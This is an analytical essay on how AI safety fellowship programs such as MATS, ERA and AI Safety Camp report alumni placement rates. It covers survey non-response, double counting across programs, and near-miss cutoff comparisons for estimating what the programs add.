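Counting independent researchers is reasonable if the question is whether alumni stayed in the field. Some prefer to set their own direction, and one respondent had about ten project ideas they wanted to pursue alone. Others were independent because they had found nothing better. One had been applying for years to any safety position that fitted their constraints, and found short-term grants too stressful. Another described independent work as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Of all respondents, 78% counted as doing alignment work, the headline measure of success, and 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations, so at least 12 people were in both groups.

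Independent researchers are hard to classify under the audition model. No employer hired them, so counting them as placements makes the auditions look more successful than they were. But many live on grants, and a grantmaker may well read applicants' fellowship papers or ask their mentors about them, much as an employer would. It would help to separate researchers with grants from those without, but the 2024 survey report doesn't do this.

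In the dataset of nine programs, 72 of the 647 people (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one the researcher had listed them under. The share was 20.2% at ERA, a British program for junior researchers, and 6.9% at MATS. If the researcher counted all 72 as working in AI safety and all were still in their later fellowship, no longer counting them as placed would lower the placement rate from about 80% to about 69%. The real effect must be smaller, because many will have finished and moved on to jobs.

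The researcher thought that so many repeat fellowships looked inefficient, since all nine programs are meant to lead directly to work. A reader disagreed because a fellowship may be three months of funding and mentorship for a career change, and some people will need six months. On that view, a second fellowship is a normal part of training. It is still weak evidence that the first one worked as an audition, unless the second program selected the fellow because of the earlier project.

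**Other roles at frontier developers.** Estimates of how many alumni went to work on capabilities vary widely. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) had done so. The outside researcher's estimate of 4.5% is higher, but it includes any job at a frontier developer that isn't clearly on a safety team, which could include policy or security. In a later online discussion, someone who referred to MATS's alumni as "our alumni" cited long-term career data showing eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If about 80% of alumni worked in safety, that ratio would put about 10% in capabilities.

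Some jobs belong in both categories. MATS staff explained that alumni on safety teams at the large developers generally described themselves as working on alignment or control, and that some also ticked capabilities. The overlap is worse in the third-quarter 2025 survey. In MATS's results table, between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organization, and between 50% and 100% worked at a frontier lab. For the extension of the summer 2025 cohort, the shares were 94% and 100%, so nearly everyone appears in both columns. Those 18 people could hardly all have been working at frontier developers, since their fellowship was under way or had barely ended when MATS ran the survey. The accompanying text gives a lower range for work at safety organizations, 50% to over 80%. Because of these discrepancies, the survey can't be used to estimate how many alumni went to frontier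 developers.

Jobs at those companies were also difficult to get, at least in 2024. Almost all the fellows who answered a survey at the end of the spring 2024 extension hoped to join an existing safety organization, and many listed a frontier developer as their first choice. Five months later, MATS could identify no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier developer and succeeded, though one did get a technical job at such a company that was unrelated to safety. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that at the end of the main program, before the extension, mentors had judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get an offer from a developer's safety team. The mentors may still have been right about many of them, because the forecasts had no deadline and a fellow who went straight into a job would not have taken the extension.

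Anthropic's program may soon raise the same difficulty. In the May advertisement, the company said it was expanding the fellowship to teams beyond safety research, and listed separate tracks for security, economics, reinforcement learning, and the systems used to train and run models. A fellow on the reinforcement learning track who receives a full-time offer would count toward a 25–50% offer rate, but whether that fellow should count toward a placement rate in AI safety depends on the job.

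### Whether a job at a frontier developer is a success

With better definitions, readers would know how many alumni work at Anthropic or OpenAI, and on which teams, but they would still disagree about whether those jobs are a good outcome. One reader of the nine-program dataset said the biggest unanswered question was how many fellows had gone to the companies "creating the risks", which companies they had joined, and in which roles.

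One argument for the programs rests on how few safety researchers there are. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a program that sent 500 people to each side would lower the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. If an additional person achieves more in the smaller group, the program does some good even though half its alumni work on making AI more powerful. The actual share of alumni who work on safety is much higher than half. The person who cited the 8:1 ratio thought that one new safety researcher might offset as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 was also a reasonable guess.

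With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, the program does net harm only if an additional capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much damage as an additional safety researcher does good. Few defenders of the programs would accept a ratio that high. But the calculation assumes that everyone with a safety job reduces the danger, which critics of the developers dispute. If work on a safety team mostly helps a company release its next model sooner, some of the eight should be counted with the capabilities researchers.

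Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern deep learning, takes roughly this position. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026, he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio was therefore also recruiting, and said openly that organizations like his lacked people.

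Some safety researchers had already made that choice. Joe Benton, an Astra mentor, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes all frontier companies to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would harm them too much. He regards this as an industry-wide problem and doesn't single out Anthropic.

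Others have moved in the opposite direction. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and the document that describes how it should behave. A researcher at a nonprofit can study or criticize Claude's character, but Anthropic's employees decide what it will be. Jobs like his make the strongest case for counting work at AI companies as a success, because they can directly affect a widely used model.

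The disagreement is partly about who would take the job otherwise. If good candidates are as scarce as Kidd says, Anthropic's safety work suffers when a researcher leaves for METR or LawZero, but the new employer gains someone it could not easily have found elsewhere. Bengio's advice therefore depends on whether the researcher would do more good at an independent organization than at the company, and knowing that candidates are scarce isn't enough to tell.

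Most published placement rates would not show any of these moves. An alum who moved between Anthropic's safety team and METR, in either direction, would count as working in AI safety before and after. A fellow who joined Anthropic would count as a success in the company's own figure, but Bengio might see the same decision as a loss. Programs could make their records useful to both sides by publishing how many alumni work at each employer, with safety teams listed separately. Readers could then decide which jobs to count.

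## Who is missing from the figures, and who is counted twice

A placement rate can be inaccurate even if everyone agrees on which jobs count. The alumni included in the figure may differ from the rest, and two or three programs may each report the same person's job as a success.

### Alumni who don't reply

MATS reported that the 72 people who answered its 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni of its first four programs. Those programs therefore had about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them didn't answer. Of the 72 who did, 56 were doing alignment work, either for an organization or independently. The share of all alumni doing alignment work depends on what the people who didn't answer were doing.

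| Share of the 85 non-respondents in alignment work | Alumni in alignment work | Rate for all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36% |
| 39%, half the respondents' rate | 89 | 57% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

The headline figure of 78% is right for the whole group only if non-respondents were as likely to be in the field as respondents. People with good news are often keener to answer a survey from their old program. If non-respondents did no better than respondents, the top of the range falls from 90% to 78%. If we also assume, for instance, that they were at least half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the bottom rises to 57%. The second assumption seems reasonable for people who had gone through a competitive selection and spent months on safety research, but the survey doesn't confirm it. Non-response may also bias the figure downward to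 some extent, because alumni who are looking for work have a reason to stay in touch and those with demanding jobs may not bother.

People who answer late sometimes resemble those who never answer. Two of the three alumni who told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities replied late, and MATS left them out of its statistics. The three described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", "Pretraining team at Anthropic", and work on safety-related startups at an incubator. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.) So at least one of the late repliers worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Two people are very weak evidence about the alumni who never answered, but the survey can't rule out a much larger move into capabilities. The statistics include one capabilities worker among 72 respondents, which is compatible with anything from under 1% to 55%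 of all alumni.

MATS could narrow these ranges with little work by looking up public profiles, because it knows who its alumni are. Suppose it checked 30 of the 85 non-respondents, chosen at random, and found 18 of them in alignment work. The best estimate for all 157 alumni would then be 68%, with a margin of error from about 60% to 76%. Looking up all 85 would take about two working days at ten minutes each. If ten of them had no usable profile, the remaining range would be only six percentage points wide. MATS staff had said that a search of this kind was under way, and the 80% that MATS later advertised may come from it, but MATS gave no method in its call for the summer 2026 cohort.

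Missing replies can also distort the apparent link between papers and jobs, which is a more serious problem for testing the audition model. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 25 have a paper and a safety job, 25 have only a paper, 25 have only a job, and 25 have neither. Half the people with papers have jobs, and so do half the people without, so papers make no difference. But if the 25 with neither ignore the survey, the results will show jobs for half the people with papers and everyone without one. It would look as if publishing had hurt people's chances of getting a job.

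The follow-up to the spring 2024 extension has similar gaps. Half of the 36 fellows replied, and 11 of those 18 were working full time on AI safety, so the rate for all 36 lies between 31% and 81%. The share without employment lies between 8% and 58%. MATS also surveyed fellows about their career plans at the end of the extension, and the 16 replies came mainly from people at its London office, although 45% of the cohort worked remotely. Many remote fellows had stayed away for visa or personal reasons, and fellows from outside the US often worried that visas would limit their job options. The replies may therefore underrepresent the fellows with the least access to jobs.

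Even a full response would have covered only fellows who got into the extension. Fifty applied, 14 of them were turned down, and other fellows never applied. A placement rate for extension fellows is therefore weak evidence of how people who left after the main program fared.

### Alumni who can't be found online

Christopher Clay compiled the dataset of nine programs from LinkedIn profiles instead of surveys. Clay explains in *Where do AI safety fellows go* that it covers only fellows who mention their program on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. The counts for individual programs fit that estimate. Clay found 218 MATS profiles when MATS was reporting 446 fellows. For ERA, Clay found 84, while ERA's *Alumni outcomes* gives a total of more than 200 across its programs.

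The dataset is nine times the size of the 2024 MATS survey, but its possible error is no smaller. If the 647 profiles make up half of all alumni, and 80% of the people profiled are in AI safety, the true share of alumni in the field is between 40% and 90%. If the profiles make up a third, it is between 27% and 93%.

A reader of Clay's post suggested that some alumni might leave MATS off their profiles because they now work outside the field, where the name means little to employers, and others because they are senior enough to want fewer messages from strangers. The reader thought the first group was probably larger, in which case the true placement rate is below 80%. A program can avoid part of this bias by starting from its own list of participants, since it can then find an alum's current job even if their profile doesn't mention the fellowship.

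ERA's alumni page lists 27 people working on risks from advanced AI, at organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, but doesn't give a placement rate. Those 27 are at most 14% of ERA's fellows, and ERA chose them because they are doing relevant work, so the list can't be used to estimate how the others fared.

### Older and newer cohorts

When a program checks on all its alumni on the same day, some have had far more time to find a job than others. Suppose that in every cohort 50% of fellows have a safety job after six months, 70% after a year and 80% after two years. A program with one cohort of 100 at each stage would report 67%. If its cohorts had instead grown from 50 fellows to 100 and then 200, it would report 60%, even though the share with jobs at each stage was the same.

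MATS is growing so quickly that nearly 30% of the alumni it counted in August 2026 had been added since its call for that summer's cohort. It sensibly leaves recent graduates out of some of its figures, but it has changed the cutoff. The 80% figure for pre-2025 graduates covers only people who had had about a year or more to find work, while the later 75% figure includes some who had had less than eight months.

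The job market also changes. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that during the funding boom of summer 2022 "everyone moved to the bay", meaning the San Francisco Bay Area, but very few got jobs. He thought they had come about two years too soon. An alum from 2022 who is employed today may have been hired because the field later grew, and a 2026 graduate may face more competition from other fellows.

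Following every cohort for the same length of time, say 18 months, would remove the differences in waiting time but not the changes in the job market. Figures for the summer 2026 cohort would also not be available until around the start of 2028. Programs would still have to say whether they count alumni who hold a safety job at that point or alumni who have held one at any time, because a rate based on the second group does not fall when people leave those jobs.

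Placement figures for a first cohort are especially hard to apply to later ones. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for a program starting in September 2026, still gives only the "over 80%" placement rate for Astra's first cohort. Constellation (2025) had advertised a second fellowship a year earlier, to last three to six months. It may have been too soon to calculate a fair placement rate for those fellows, but 2026 applicants would be joining a program that had already changed since the first cohort.

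A program's placement rate may also fall as it grows because openings don't grow as fast. If employers have room for 16 people from a cohort of 20, the placement rate is 80%. If the cohort triples to 60 and the openings only double to 32, the rate drops to 53% even if the new fellows are just as good.

Anthropic's publication figures fell in the same way. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the program began with places for 10 to 15 people, and over 80% of the first cohort produced papers. Anthropic now says that over 65% of fellows across all cohorts have published work. The program has shrunk from six months to four, and some recent fellows are probably still writing, so the lower figure doesn't mean that later fellows were weaker. But a prediction for the expanded program based on the first cohort would have been too optimistic.

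### One job, several programs

According to ERA, Claire Dennis was an ERA fellow in 2023 and then a research scholar at GovAI, and she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. (ERA's list of alumni and their employers still has her at GovAI.) ERA and GovAI could each reasonably count her as a success, but adding their figures together would then count her twice.

Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the program under which Clay listed them and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done one both before and after. The real numbers are probably higher, because people are less likely to put less competitive programs on LinkedIn.

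Double counting inflates the total when a funder adds up the results of several programs, though it doesn't affect any single program's placement rate. If 80% of Clay's 647 people work in AI safety, that is 518 people. If every program they attended reported them, and those who did several fellowships found work at the same rate as the rest, the programs would report at least 639 placements, 23% more than the actual number.

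Fellows who do more than one program tend to do ERA earlier and MATS later. At ERA, 9.5% of fellows had done another fellowship before and 20.2% did one afterwards, and Clay concluded that ERA works partly as a feeder for other programs. At MATS, 15.1% had done another fellowship before and 6.9% did one afterwards. The most common moves involving MATS were to or from SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7), all of which take people with less experience. MATS may therefore be the last program its fellows do before a job, and get credit for skills they learned or papers they wrote elsewhere.

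The order of the programs matters for the audition model because a project can help someone win a fellowship instead of a job. Suppose a researcher's chance of a safety job is 20% before ERA, 35% after it and 60% after MATS, and she then gets one. ERA raised her chance by 15 percentage points and MATS by 25, but each can report a full placement. Her ERA paper may have got her into MATS without influencing her eventual employer.

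Some people also repeat the same program. One commenter on Clay's post found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. A program that adds up its cohort sizes will count those people twice and overstate the number of people trained by about a tenth. The placement rate will change little unless returning fellows do much better or worse than others.

### The 2025 survey of MATS alumni

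MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 has nearly all of these problems. The results come from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis of MATS data generated on 10 May 2026, whereas the 2024 survey had a signed report. The table of outcomes includes only 106 of the 123 replies because it covers only people whose latest cohort was the fourth or later.

| Latest phase attended | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | At an AI safety organization | At a "frontier lab" |
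|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Its extension | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summer 2024 | 11 | 64% | 100% | 91% |
| Its extension | 12 | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 10 | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Its extension | 20 | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| Summer 2025 | 15 | 40% | 100% | 87% |
| Its extension | 18 | 33% | 94% | 100% |

The publication column looks plausible because fellows from summer 2025 had published much less than earlier fellows, as one would expect of people who had just finished or were still in the program. The employment columns show no such difference.

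The rows add up to about 101 of 106 respondents at safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 would have to be in both columns. Someone on Anthropic's safety team might belong in both, but it is unlikely that three quarters of the sample do. Current fellows may have named MATS itself as their safety organization, or the software may have read any answer to a question about employers as a yes. The written summary gives a lower range for safety organizations, 50% to over 80%, which is more believable.

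Response rates also varied between cohorts. Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* puts the summer 2025 cohort at 98 fellows, and the two rows for that cohort cover 33 of them, or about a third. The spring 2024 extension had 36 fellows, and its row covers four. A rate of 100% for four people is almost no evidence about the other 32, especially since MATS had found several fellows from that extension out of work in December 2024.

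The analysis treats the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact because the alumni who replied may have done better than those who didn't. That is reasonable for the share with safety jobs. But the analysis also treats blank answers as "no", so an alum who published a paper but skipped the question counts as unpublished. The publication and funding rates could therefore be too low for the people who replied.

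## What would have happened without the program

A fellowship that admitted only people who were about to get safety jobs anyway could report an excellent placement rate without changing anyone's career. MATS makes one offer for every 18 applicants, which is selective enough to make this a concern. In his comments on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them the resources they need to succeed. That makes sense for a program that wants good research, but it means the placement rate reflects both what the fellows brought and what the program added.

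Kidd argued that the best applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, but some of them would have found a job during the nine to fifteen months that most fellows stay.

### The audit of 17 programs

In a 2026 audit of 17 programs, Thomas-Walters used AI tools to find what each had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page. Two programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures, two published caveats alongside their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. None has published a comparison group, though all could have assembled one because they score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on what participants said about it.

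She also found that some of the most impressive figures appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs, a research program in London, reported a placement rate of 90% in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship reported 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it did not define such roles or say how many graduates it had counted.

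Thomas-Walters concluded that the richest organizations tended to share the fewest details. She contrasted them mainly with AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd replied that the camp did so because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programs had little reason to. He also pointed out that MATS has the most money of these programs and shares a lot of data. His explanation is plausible, but it implies that programs publish evaluations when they need money and that funders have not made evaluation a condition of funding.

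MATS found in a 2024 survey of its alumni that 30% of respondents would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month for fellows in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considered this result among the most telling. She argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be reporting the effect of its selection as the effect of its program.

The 30% figure is weaker evidence than she suggests. Someone may be willing to work unpaid because they expect the program to transform their prospects, in which case the program matters a great deal to them. Willingness to work unpaid also depends on savings, and the alumni answered after learning what the program was worth. The figure does suggest that MATS could have attracted some of its fellows for less money.

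The alumni's direct answers about the counterfactual are also hard to use. In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That group could include both someone who saw a 10% chance that the paper depended on MATS and someone who saw a 90% chance. On another question, which produced more precise answers, 10% said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

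Individual accounts can be more convincing because they give details that others could check. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Kidd quoted him as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus thought that a research agenda like his group's would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Not all alumni credited MATS with improving their careers. One wrote that they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

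### New researchers from AI Safety Camp

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, outside assessors Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count how many careers the camp had changed. They looked up 101 participants from three online camps and searched for people who had first published on AI or AI safety after attending. They excluded papers from the camp project itself and any follow-up work.

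They found 21 such people. Some already had research experience in AI or a related field and may not have needed the camp, so the assessors examined each case and judged that 8 had plausibly changed direction after attending. One was Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood. They thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in the career of Rai Pokorny, a Google software engineer who later joined a safety team at OpenAI. Both would count equally in a placement record.

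Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. The results depend heavily on how one counts:

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents working on AI safety, including side projects | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Respondents who called the camp pivotal to starting alignment work | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Tracked participants who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
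| Tracked participants who plausibly changed direction | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| The same 4 respondents as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The assessors estimated that the camp brought 5–10% of participants into safety research, and gave that range a 70% chance of being right. At the camp's proposed budgets, their middle estimates were $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. So although 71% of respondents were doing some safety work, the camp may have brought in fewer than one participant in ten.

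Even the 8% may be too high. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and that those who seemed to make a leap after it might have made one anyway. They compared participants before and after the camp, at a time when the field was growing, and had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend. On the other hand, counting publications misses anyone who went into safety work that doesn't lead to papers. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and the directors of Arb, the research group that carried it out, are camp alumni. Holton investigated independently, though, and said he had expected to find almost nobody who owed their career to the camp.

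### The person and the job

Thomas-Walters argued that a placement grows the field only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

Suppose that 80 of a program's 100 fellows get safety jobs, and that 65% of near-miss applicants, those who scored just below the admission cutoff, get such jobs without the program. If the near-misses are a fair guide to what would have happened to the fellows, the program put 15 extra people into jobs. Now suppose that employers would have filled 70% of those 15 jobs equally well with other candidates. Then only 4.5 of the 80 placements added something the field would otherwise have lacked.

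The 70% is invented, and the answer depends on it as much as on the 65%. If only 20% of the jobs would have been filled equally well, 12 points would remain. Kidd's view that candidates often don't meet employers' standards suggests that the share is low. But it may be high for junior posts, because Żurek's review of the talent market found that the field was mainly short of experienced people such as senior mentors and grantmakers.

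None of the 17 programs has published evidence on what would have happened without the program. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that had come close. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not been considering until 80,000 Hours suggested them. In the discussion under her audit, Thomas-Walters proposed asking hiring managers, at the moment they hire, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied.

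Competition for jobs can also distort the comparison with near-misses. In a hypothetical case, 200 equally good applicants compete for 145 jobs, and a fellowship admits half of them. Afterwards 80 fellows and 65 near-misses have jobs, a gap of 15 percentage points. Without the fellowship, the same 200 people would still have filled 145 jobs, with 72 or 73 from each half. The program therefore raised its fellows' placement rate by about 7.5 points and lowered the rejected applicants' rate by the same amount, without adding anyone to the field.

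Founders are an exception because they create jobs instead of taking them. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, MATS deserves some credit for every job there, including those held by people who never attended a fellowship.

Employers may benefit even when a program changes nobody's career. A reader of the audit suggested that programs save employers the effort of finding and assessing candidates, so some of what looks like mere selection is a useful service. Thomas-Walters agreed, and proposed asking hiring managers how much work it would have taken to find the same person themselves. If each of 80 hires saved senior staff 40 hours, the total would be 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. Mentoring would offset part of that, since mentors who meet each of 100 fellows for an hour a week over 12 weeks spend at least 1,200 hours. The saving would fit the observation form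 of the audition model.

### How a cutoff can replace an experiment

The surest way to measure what a program adds would be to admit people by lottery. Regression discontinuity comes close by comparing people just above and just below an admission cutoff. If the cutoff is 75, somebody who scored 75 is probably very similar to somebody who scored 74, but only the first is admitted.

Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would overstate a program's effect. Suppose that a program admits everyone who scores at least 75 out of 100, that an applicant's percentage chance of getting a safety job without the program is their score minus 10, and that the program adds 15 points to that chance. Fellows score 85 on average, so 90% of them get jobs, while rejected applicants score 55 on average, so 45% do. The gap is 45 points, three times the program's real effect. Fellows at the cutoff have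 an 80% chance and applicants just below it have about 65%, so comparing these two groups gives roughly the correct 15 points.

A study of an old application round would work as follows:

1. Collect every applicant's score and find the cutoff.
2. Look up the same outcome for everyone after the same length of time, such as full-time safety work 18 months after the decision.
3. Plot the share of people with that outcome against their scores, and fit one line to those below the cutoff and another to those above it.
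4. Extend both lines to the cutoff. The gap between them there is the estimated effect of admission.
5. Check that nothing else jumps at the same point. If people just above the cutoff already had more papers when they applied, the two groups weren't comparable.

Thomas-Walters proposed this design because programs already have the scores, and much of the rest is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Nobody would have to answer a survey. But applicants gave their data for an admission decision, so she noted that programs would need new consent or a documented legal justification to use it, and should analyze it without names.

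### Dutch research grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) reports a study like this on a program that resembles a fellowship in some ways. It examined €250,000 grants that the Netherlands' national research funder gave to people who had recently finished a PhD. Committees scored the applicants, and every winner had a higher score than every loser in the same competition. To align the competitions, the researchers counted ranks from each cutoff. They then compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

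| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original award. Later funding did not differ significantly between applicants at other neighboring ranks, so it is unlikely that the winners were simply better scientists.

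Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or h-index, so the grant did not detectably improve the winners' research record. They thought the award might have impressed later reviewers, or given the winners time to write better proposals. Some of the gap arose because losers applied less often. Out of every 100 losers, 40 applied and 10 won, a success rate of 25%. If 59 had applied and succeeded at the same rate, about 15 would have won. By this calculation, the difference in application rates explains roughly a third of the 16-point gap.

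This result makes any study of fellowships harder to interpret. If a rejection from MATS persuades a good researcher to give up on AI safety, comparing fellows with near-misses will make MATS look more useful than it is, because the near-misses will do worse than they would have if the program had never existed. Bol and colleagues suggested telling unsuccessful applicants how close they had come, which costs nothing and might encourage some of them to keep applying.

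The Dutch numbers are also probably too large to expect elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison with 14 grant programs from six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20% of early winners later won another grant, against 18% of those who had missed out, a gap that could be due to chance. A model of all the applicants did suggest a real advantage, mostly because early winners applied more often, with no sign that reviewers favored them. In the United Kingdom, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early grants led to more research income later but made no difference to other academic outputs in the overall sample. However, women who won grants improved their citations more than women who did not.

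### Finding a cutoff at MATS

MATS doesn't admit people by a single score, because mentors make the final choice. For the summer 2026 cohort, mentors' rankings followed the language model's scores only loosely. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 applicants for experimental work into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 38% of the top tenth, 2% of the fourth-lowest, 30% of the third-lowest and 19% of the bottom tenth.

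A study could compare applicants just above and just below the score needed to reach the last stage, but reaching that stage adds little to their chance of admission. Mentors would rank about 19% of the people just above the line. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that two thirds of all ranked applicants got an offer. At that rate, people just above the line would have about a 13% chance of admission. If MATS raised each fellow's chance of a job by 15 percentage points, the share with jobs would differ by only 2 points between the two groups. Detecting that would take about 8,800 people on each side.

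Mentors' lists allow a better comparison. An evaluator can compare the last person to get an offer in each research stream with the first person on its waiting list, then combine the streams by rank, as Bol and colleagues did with committees. Everyone compared would have impressed a mentor enough to be ranked.

People next to each other on such a list are probably similar, because selection is imprecise. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows in three earlier cohorts. These figures somewhat exaggerate the imprecision, because they cover only people who got in, who differ less from one another than applicants do. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues, in which the two who turned out strongest were initially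 rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The main obstacle is sample size. The table shows how many people a simple comparison needs in each group if 80% of fellows get jobs. It assumes the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Placement rate of near-misses | Difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | about 80 |
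| 65% | 15 points | about 135 |
| 70% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 75% | 5 points | about 1,090 |

MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, fewer than half of the 135 it would need to detect a difference of 15 points. With 63 people in each group, a measured difference of 15 points would have a confidence interval from about zero to 30. A full regression discontinuity needs more people, because it must also estimate how outcomes change with scores. But MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could gather enough waitlisted people for the simple comparison within about a year. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time and would have to work with other programs, as Thomas-Walters recommends. The result would be an average across programs and might not apply well to any one of them.

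One reader of the audit worried that funders would take an inconclusive result from a small study as proof that the programs don't work. Another answered that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none, and that even imprecise results can improve a decision. With an estimated range of zero to 30 points, a funder could at least rule out a gap as large as 40.

Some near-misses also get into a fellowship later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to the summer 2026 cohort had applied to MATS before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up nearly half of everyone ranked. If a fifth of near-misses got in a year later and benefited as much as those admitted the first time, a true effect of 15 points would look like 12. Researchers can correct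 for this by dividing the 12 points by the 80% who stayed out. It is harder to correct for near-misses who join Astra or LASR instead, because the study then compares MATS with other programs rather than with no program.

### The debate about measuring

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS cares more about speeding up careers than about whether its fellows would have been hired eventually. A comparison at 18 months could miss that benefit, since a fellow who starts a job after 9 months and a near-miss who starts after 15 would both count as employed. Thomas-Walters answered that time to first job is easy to observe and could be the outcome instead. Counting each person's months of safety work over three years would capture both how quickly people start and any lasting changes.

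Another commenter, who works in global health, wanted MATS to admit one cohort partly by lottery among its best applicants. Kidd objected that MATS can't make its volunteer mentors, who want only the best fellows, accept people at random. He also thought advanced AI might be so close that every cohort matters, while useful results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past rounds, which wouldn't affect admissions or take up mentors' time.

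The commenter had a different worry about such a study: a program could analyze its own data in private and publish only if the result was flattering. To prevent this, someone else suggested publishing the definitions and planned analysis in advance and having people code the outcomes without knowing who had been admitted.

Funders may already know more about MATS's impact than the public does. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has investigated it several times in great detail but has never published the investigations. He thought its staff might judge such programs better than outside evaluators because the work requires technical knowledge of AI safety, though he agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable. One critic replied that a funder mainly tries to find the best grant available, which is a different task from measuring what a program changed. Outsiders can't tell whether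 the unpublished investigations included rejected applicants.

A person who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, doubted that people near the cutoff were the right people to study. ML4Good expects the top three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a near-miss study would never find anyone comparable to those three who had been turned away. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the biggest difference to people near the cutoff. She accepted that her design is more useful for deciding whether to fund 70 places instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

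Her reply works only if the top fellows' advantage in impact is modest. Suppose a top fellow achieves 50 times as much in a safety job as a marginal fellow. Raising the top fellow's chance of getting there by 2 percentage points is then worth as much as one marginal fellow's entire safety career, while raising a marginal fellow's chance by 15 points is worth 0.15 of one. The program could therefore be very valuable even if a near-miss study found no effect, but the claim that its value lies with a few top fellows would need separate evidence.

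The audit has already led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. A representative said that the assessment gave a response rate, an estimate for people who hadn't replied, a full cost per outcome, and caveats, and that ML4Good had chosen its measures before surveying alumni. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort. Kidd said that MATS was updating its own impact analysis. No program appears to have published a comparison with rejected applicants since the audit. MATS has much of the material for one, but *MATS fellow selection* reports later outcomes only for people who got in.

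### Admission is more than a paper

Even an ideal near-miss study would leave the audition model largely untested, because it would measure the effect of everything that comes with admission, not just the paper.

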